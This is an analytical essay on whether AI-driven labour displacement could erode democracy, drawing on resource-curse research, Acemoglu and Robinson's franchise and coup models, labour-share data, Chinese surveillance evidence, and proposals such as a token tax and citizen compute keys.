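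If Andersen and Ross are right, the resource curse depends on the ruler getting the money. Drago and Laine themselves expect the profits from AI to go first to AI companies. A government would receive only what it could tax, so it might come to depend on a few firms instead of millions of workers. Its position would differ from that of a king who owns the oil wells, though the result could be just as bad for workers.

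Norway is the usual counterexample. It has saved its oil profits in a public fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and it remains one of the world's most democratic countries. Drago and Laine quote the economist Steinar Holden, who warns against treating Norway as a model because it already had a stable democracy, honest officials and a critical press when it found oil. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but those already fairly democratic did not.

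This is encouraging for today's democracies, which would already have their institutions in place when AI arrives, as Norway did when it found oil. However, by Drago and Laine's own figure, about 70 percent of Norway's government revenue comes from sources other than oil, so the state still needs Norwegians to work and pay taxes. Norway shows that good institutions can handle a large windfall, but not whether they would survive if the state no longer needed its people's work and taxes.

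A comparison between two dictatorships comes closer to such a test. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, 159 of every thousand children born in 1971 died young, and by 2010 the figure was 9. In Equatorial Guinea it fell only from 263 to 109. Neither ruler relied on taxing his people, so a need for tax revenue cannot explain the difference. Drago and Laine take the comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which they say was credible in Oman and led the sultan to build a welfare state.

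Oman is hard to reconcile with the intelligence curse, because people whose work the state hardly needed still won schools and clinics by posing a threat to it. Drago and Laine answer that a ruler who has bought off his people can later return to repression, and that AI will help states detect threats early. The first point is the commitment problem, which they reach without using the model. Yet Oman's public services kept improving for four decades. Omanis did not get the power to choose their government, which is also the outcome in the model when the elite can keep the peace by paying.

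### Arguments that run through inequality

AI might harm democracy even if states still needed workers. In *AI's economic peril to democracy*, Bell and Korinek (2024) describe how inequality and a weakened democracy can reinforce each other. If the gains from AI go to a few people, the rich gain more influence over politics, while corruption, populism and public anger grow. The weakened democracy is then less able to tax or regulate, so inequality rises further. Bell and Korinek think a sudden shock, such as AI displacing many workers, could speed this up and leave a country stuck with high income inequality and little say for ordinary people.

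The second half of the loop has less support than the first. Acemoglu, Robinson and their colleagues found that gaining democracy doesn't reliably narrow the gap between rich and poor, so losing some democracy may not reliably widen it.

Von Knebel also expects inequality to turn elites against democracy by giving the rich more to lose from redistribution. In the 2000 model, inequality has the opposite effect. The two views differ over whether the rich can refuse democracy, and Aidt and Jensen's finding on inequality fits von Knebel's view better.

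In February 2026 Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that if the United States keeps destroying jobs and creating inequality, its democracy "is not going to survive". In June, in an interview that Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, he considered what would happen if 30 or 40 percent of new graduates could not find jobs. "Wherever that has happened in the past, you've had revolutions," he said, though he added that revolutions are unpredictable and depend on repression and redistribution. He listed no cases to support this broad claim. If he is right, mass unemployment would make revolt more likely while taking away workers' power to strike, whereas Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken both the threat of revolt and the power to strike.

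Acemoglu's recent book, *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, gives work a larger role than the 2000 model did. *Retooling to help democracy revive* (Dizikes 2026) reports that Acemoglu believes industrial economies created the shared prosperity around which democracy organised, and that he regards trade unions as a form of local self-government. In *A Conversation on Liberal Democracy* (Bardhan 2026), he calls the labour movement an important countervailing power. In this argument workers matter because they organise, which is different from the state needing them.

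There are early signs of the discontent that Bell and Korinek describe. Jacobs surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India for *What is Work For?* (2026). People who expected AI to damage jobs in their industry were more likely to think the political system was rigged, especially if they valued their work for more than the pay. This does not show that one belief causes the other, because pessimists may expect the worst of both AI and politics.

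### What has happened to workers so far

If AI is making workers less necessary, we might expect labour's share of national income to fall. Estimates of how far it has already fallen in the United States differ. Kulveit and colleagues describe it as remarkably stable at around 60 percent for more than a century. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, cite official figures that drop from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, but the series they use for their own estimates falls by 0.1 percent a year from 1954 to 2019, or about 6 percent in total. Tyler Cowen, hosting the Conversations with Tyler episode *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), put the fall at two percentage points, from 62 to 60 percent, after counting pay in company shares. On all of these figures, workers still receive more than half of national income.

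A falling share does not have to mean falling wages. The average wage w equals labour's share λ times output per hour of work:

w = λ × (Y/L)

Suppose an hour of work produces $100 and workers get 60 percent of it, so the wage is $60. If automation raises output to $120 and cuts workers' share to 55 percent, the wage rises to $66. Wages rise as long as output per hour grows by a larger percentage than the share falls. Autor and Kausik estimate that in the United States each 1 percent fall in labour's share has raised wages by about 2.4 percent, and that the falling share accounts for about 16 percent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. They assume competitive markets, however, and if the share fell because dominant firms were taking a larger cut, that would lower wages.

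This is good news about past automation, but it doesn't settle the argument about AI. In the same formula, the wage is zero when labour's share is zero, so wages that rise as the share falls must eventually drop if it reaches zero. Kulveit and colleagues include a simulation in which wages climb for years and then collapse shortly before AI can do everything. Pay can therefore rise while workers become steadily less necessary. Autor and Kausik themselves warn that if workers own little of the capital, their countries may come to resemble mineral-rich states run by a few people, though they too mention Norway as an exception.

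Acemoglu told Cowen much the same about wages, but he gave more credit to new kinds of work than to automation. He said that 40 to 50 percent of work in the United States today is connected with tasks that did not exist before. When American manufacturers brought in robots quickly in the 1990s and 2000s without creating enough new tasks, wages fell for workers such as welders and painters. In *When We Are No Longer Needed*, von Knebel (2025) expects workers whom AI can replace to lose the power to strike or threaten to quit, but he concedes that some earlier technologies made workers more productive and strengthened their bargaining position.

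The recent record on pay and jobs is mixed. The economist David Autor told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that Americans in the bottom half of the wage distribution have seen fairly strong wage growth since about 2015, first because of higher minimum wages and then because of a shortage of workers after the pandemic. But in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to show that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the American occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by more than a tenth relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar fall.

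Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, describes how AI could hurt workers without replacing any of them. Companies are investing heavily in data centres, which employ very few people, and this draws money away from housing and factories, which employ many. He says labour's share of income was already falling fast before the AI boom and expects it to fall faster now. He forecasts slower wage growth, and possibly lower real wages, but not mass unemployment.

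Other forecasts vary much more widely. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that companies would profitably automate only about 5 percent of tasks in the near term. He based this partly on current models' poor handling of complicated real-world work, a judgement that may soon be out of date. Drago and Laine expect firms to stop hiring juniors, then cut middle managers, and in some cases end up with no human employees. *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) compares existing models of which occupations are most at risk and finds that their results differ widely.

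Labour's share of income is a better guide to a government's need for taxpayers than to the leverage workers gain by striking, which depends on what the strike stops. In late 1978 a few tens of thousands of Iranian oil workers, a tiny part of the country's workforce, cut oil exports almost to nothing and helped bring down the Shah. Iran was a rentier state that could manage without most of its taxpayers, but it still depended on the workers who produced its oil.

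## Whether democratic rights survive when workers lose leverage

In the 2000 model, a strike in a quiet period costs the rich nothing, so AI could replace every worker without directly changing who gets the vote. It could still change how much people would gain by revolting, how much the rich own, and how often a threat of revolt arises, but these changes would not all affect voting rights in the same direction.

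### Changing the numbers in the model

The figures in this part are new calculations, not Acemoglu and Robinson's published results. They start from the earlier worked example, in which each poor person has 1 unit of capital, each rich person has 11, and μ is 0.4 in threatening periods.

*Institutional Change and Democratization* (Acemoglu 2019), a set of lecture slides, gives a rule for when revolt tempts the poor: the rich must receive a larger share of income than the fighting would destroy. In the example, the rich receive 73 percent and a revolt destroys 60 percent, so the elite has to offer something. If drones and automated policing raised the destruction to 75 percent, the share of income that survives a revolt, μ, would fall from 0.4 to 0.25. A revolt would then bring each poor person 0.94 per period, compared with 1 for doing nothing, and the elite could safely refuse both money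 and the vote. Revolts always succeed in the model, but a risk of failure would have the same effect. If μ stayed at 0.4 but a revolt had only a 62.5 percent chance of success and failed rebels got nothing, the average payoff would again be 0.94.

AI could also make the rich far richer. If each rich person owned 110 units, average capital would be 22.8 and the rich would receive more than 96 percent of all income. The poor would then gain from a revolt whenever μ exceeded about 0.035, even if the fighting destroyed 96 percent of the economy. With μ still at 0.4, they would gain so much that even giving them the vote would not prevent a revolt.

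| Change | Poor person's income after a revolt | With no concessions | In a democracy | What happens in a threatening period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1 | 1.6 | Transfers or the vote, depending on q |
| μ falls to 0.25 | 0.94 | 1 | 1.6 | No concessions |
| Each rich person owns 110 | 11.4 | 1 | 7.5 | Revolution, even if the elite offers the vote |
| Both of these | 7.1 | 1 | 7.5 | Transfers or the vote, depending on q |
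| Each poor person owns 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.13 | Revolution, even if the elite offers the vote |

When both changes happen together, the vote is again just enough to keep the peace, and the elite is certain to extend it if q is below about 0.57. Automated force therefore decides the outcome only if it grows faster than what there is to seize.

Rarer threats can force the elite to extend the vote, but they can also delay it. Suppose threats arise nine years in ten and the elite prevents revolution with transfers to the poor. If surveillance cut threats to one year in five and changed nothing else, the poor would stop trusting the elite to continue the transfers, and the elite would have to extend the vote at the next threat. But if threats came once in a hundred years, the poor would wait a century on average for the next one and receive nothing in the meantime.

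In the model, losing a job changes nothing by itself, but skills count as capital, so AI that made skills worthless would leave the poor with less to lose. The last row of the table shows what happens if they lose half of what they own. Unemployment might also make it harder to organise. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites the political scientist Sam van Noort, who argues that factory employment makes mass mobilisation "both more likely to occur and more costly to suppress". If so, both q and μ could fall in a country that lost its factory jobs.

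### How an elite can take the vote back

The argument so far concerns poor people who do not yet have the vote. In today's democracies they already have it, and the 2000 model assumes that nobody can take it away. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) drops that assumption to explain countries such as Argentina, where universal male suffrage took effect in 1912, the army overthrew the government in 1930, and democracy returned and fell twice more before 1983.

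In the 2001 model the rich can mount a coup against a democracy. It always succeeds, but the turmoil destroys part of everybody's income for one period. If a share φ survives, a rich person who normally earns hʳ loses (1 − φ)hʳ. In a recession incomes drop to a fraction a of their normal level, so there is less to lose. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that the coups in Brazil in 1964, Chile in 1973 and Argentina in 1976 all came during economic difficulties. The rich stage a coup in a recession if

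β[Wʳ(E) − Wʳ(D)] − aΔʳ > a(1 − φ)hʳ

Wʳ(E) is what a rich person can expect from the next period onward under elite rule, and Wʳ(D) is the same under democracy. The term aΔʳ is the transfers that person receives this period minus the taxes they pay. It is negative, so subtracting it adds the net tax that a coup would avoid. The left side is the gain from a coup and the right side is its cost.

If the rich would lose enough from a coup, democracy is secure and voters can choose the tax rate they want. Acemoglu and Robinson think most rich countries are in this position. If the rich would lose somewhat less, voters can still prevent a coup by cutting taxes in recessions, when the rich are most tempted. The country stays democratic, but the poor benefit less from democracy. If the rich would lose even less, a tax rate of zero won't prevent a coup, because the rich know that voters will raise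 taxes again when the recession ends. This is the commitment problem in reverse, because now the poor can't make a believable promise. Such a country swings back and forth between democracy and elite rule.

Inequality gives the rich more reason to attempt a coup, because voters in an unequal country choose higher taxes and the rich gain more by escaping them. Great AI fortunes would therefore make a coup more attractive to the rich, in addition to making revolt attractive to the poor.

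The threat of revolt also protects an existing democracy, because it limits how long the rich can benefit from a coup. New calculations based on the worked example again illustrate this. A rich person gets 8.6 a year in a democracy and 11 under elite rule without transfers. Suppose the rich have one chance at a coup, in a quiet year, and the next threat of revolt would restore democracy for good. If threats arise one year in five, the rich gain from a coup unless it destroys more than 78 percent of that year's income. If no threat will ever arise again, they gain 2.4 every year forever, which is worth 24 today, so they come out ahead even if the coup wipes out the whole year's income of 11. These figures overstate the temptation in both cases, because the model leaves out the risks of failure and prison.

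### What a coup would cost

The 2001 model adds a role for workers, who can make a coup's organisers lose more by refusing to work for them. In March 1920 right-wing officers and troops seized Berlin and the elected government fled. A general strike spread across Germany, many civil servants refused to carry out orders, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI ran the railways, power stations and ministries, these services could continue during a coup. In the model, φ would then be close to 1, and the organisers would lose little by staging a coup.

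How much protection people lose depends on which jobs AI takes. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* imagines a future in which most people still have jobs, but as personal chefs, fitness instructors or podcasters. They might be well paid, but nothing essential would stop if they went on strike. The essay notes that services make up about 80 percent of the French economy, yet workers in the remaining 20 percent can still paralyse the country. On this view, office workers owe some of their political influence to truck drivers and dockers, and unemployment figures would not show that influence disappearing. The essay concedes that this idea is hard to test, because it predicts that democracies could look healthy until AI had replaced nearly everyone who does physical work.

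Coups also need soldiers. Plotters have to recruit officers, any of whom might refuse or inform the authorities. A group that controlled automated forces would need far fewer accomplices, and its members might not be rich. A president or a few generals could use such forces to seize power and then take AI companies' property as easily as voters' rights. The rich elite that Acemoglu and Robinson describe would have good reason to oppose such a coup.

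### Evidence on surveillance and repression

The most careful evidence that AI can weaken popular pressure comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched records of local unrest since the early 2010s with police purchases of facial recognition. After unrest in an area, its police bought more of the technology, mostly within three months.

The researchers used the weather to test whether the purchases worked, because police were buying in the places with the most unrest and a count of later protests would have been misleading. Weather that makes protest more likely led to less unrest in areas where the police had already built up more facial recognition. AI bought by other government departments made no such difference. Police forces that bought more facial recognition also hired fewer new staff and shifted toward desk jobs, which leaves fewer officers on the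 street who might side with a crowd.

Beraja and colleagues do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI. Facial recognition is a narrow and fairly old use of AI, so their results may understate what newer systems can do. Fewer protests could mean a lower q or a lower μ in the franchise model, and we can't tell which from the results, even though the two have opposite effects on the vote.

The technology has spread to other countries. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues 2025), the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI after unrest at home. Their political institutions tend to deteriorate around the same time, though this does not prove the imports are the cause. The economists found no similar leaning toward these regimes in AI imports from the United States.

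Strong democracies use such systems too. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six surveillance, policing and military systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found many of the features that make abuse possible in both democracies and autocracies, including weak rules against misuse and human checks that users ignore in practice. They had expected these features to differ greatly between the two. Because they picked systems that already fitted their definition of risky technology, the comparison doesn't show how common these problems are. But it suggests that a would-be autocrat in a democracy might not have to build everything from scratch.

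Bullock and colleagues expect advanced AI to let governments watch people continuously and punish even trivial offences, because analysing camera footage will cost almost nothing. They also describe the opposite danger, a state too weak to govern. Citizens, companies and criminals could use AI to hide money, invent identities and coordinate with one another, and no government might be able to follow the activity of billions of AI agents. In that case q or μ could rise. The Chinese evidence shows the state gaining the advantage, but China's government controls the cameras, the police and most of the data.

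### Whether voters could simply tax the machines

One objection is that citizens of a democracy do not have to be economically useful, because they can elect a government that taxes or part-owns AI companies and live on the proceeds. The owners' title to a data centre, like the citizens' right to vote, depends on courts and police to enforce it. AI might strengthen the law, because a machine that reliably follows legal orders is harder to bribe or persuade to break the law than an official. Democracies also have an accepted way of replacing leaders, so few rivals can plausibly claim the right to rule.

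People without jobs would not necessarily lose their rights. But laws depend on people to carry them out, and some of those people would refuse to help a president ignore an election result. If machines did that work, power would belong to whoever could change their instructions. Voters would be much safer if changing those instructions required the consent of a court and a legislature than if one person could do it alone.

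Taxing the machines could also provoke their owners. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that democracy may be harder to secure in economies that depend on natural resources, because taxes there do little economic damage, so voters choose high ones and the rich have more reason to stage a coup. Data centres might resemble oil wells in this respect if their owners could not easily move them abroad. Voters might then keep their elections by taxing less than they would like, as in the semi-secure democracies of the 2001 model. Elites might also misjudge their interests, as Treisman's histories of rulers' mistakes suggest, and attempt a coup that would leave them worse off or pass up one that would benefit them.

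### Remedies as commitment devices

Whether plans to share the gains from AI would last depends on who could cancel them later and whether those people would want to, as with the elite's offers of cash in the 2000 model.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies often charge by the token. At a 10 percent rate, a company would owe 10 cents on every dollar it billed. The cloud companies that run the models would check the token counts. If they could not verify a count, they would apply a standard rate for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model itself. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two checks do not yet work reliably and that companies running their own models could escape the tax. Countries would tax AI where customers use it,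 so even those without their own AI companies would receive revenue.

A legislature can repeal a token tax as easily as any other tax, and foreign governments might force it to. Irwin and colleagues note that the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its digital companies, and they suggest that groups of countries act together. They want governments to pass the tax early, before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. But they also suggest phasing it in only once AI profits become very large, to avoid discouraging innovation. Until then, citizens would again have only a promise. Even if the government kept that promise, citizens would still depend on it to pass the money on to them.

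*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that governments could later withhold any wealth they distribute, so it proposes distributing power as well. Each citizen would receive a unique digital key to a portion of the country's computing power. Only that citizen could activate the portion or lease it to someone else, which the paper compares to workers' ability to withhold their labour.

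The comparison is good, but it also points to some weaknesses. One person's key would matter as little as one person's strike, so citizens would have to act together, and those who lived on the rent might not be able to afford to join in. The government or the chip makers might find a way to override the keys, or they could add computing power that doesn't require them. If the keys covered half of all computing power and the total then grew tenfold without new keys, they would cover only 5 percent.

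In the 2001 model, giving people assets can protect democracy better than giving them transfers if assets are harder to take back. Once the poor own more, they vote for lower taxes, so the rich have less reason to stage a coup. Acemoglu and Robinson believe that land and education reforms helped to secure democracy in Costa Rica after 1948. But between the announcement of a reform and the handover of assets, the rich can still stop it by seizing power. Landowners' fear of reform contributed to the coups in Guatemala in 1954 and Chile in 1973, and Venezuela's military government repealed the 1948 land reform as soon as it took over. Citizens would therefore be wise to obtain assets while the economy and the army still need large numbers of people, because the rich would still lose a lot from a coup.

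Voters could make a commitment too, by limiting taxes in the constitution. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that such a limit could reassure the rich that a democracy will not take too much, and so remove the motive for a coup. AI owners might accept a token tax or citizens' keys more readily in exchange for one. But constitutions can change. A 1913 amendment removed the limits that had kept the United States from using income taxes.

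Politicians do not seem to treat AI's effect on work as urgent. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) analysed 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Even in 2026, fewer than 1 percent of speeches dealt with AI and work. Of the responses speakers proposed, 55 percent involved promoting or investing in AI, 22 percent involved regulating or restricting it (including taxes on automation), and only 2.3 percent involved compensating people for lost work or income.
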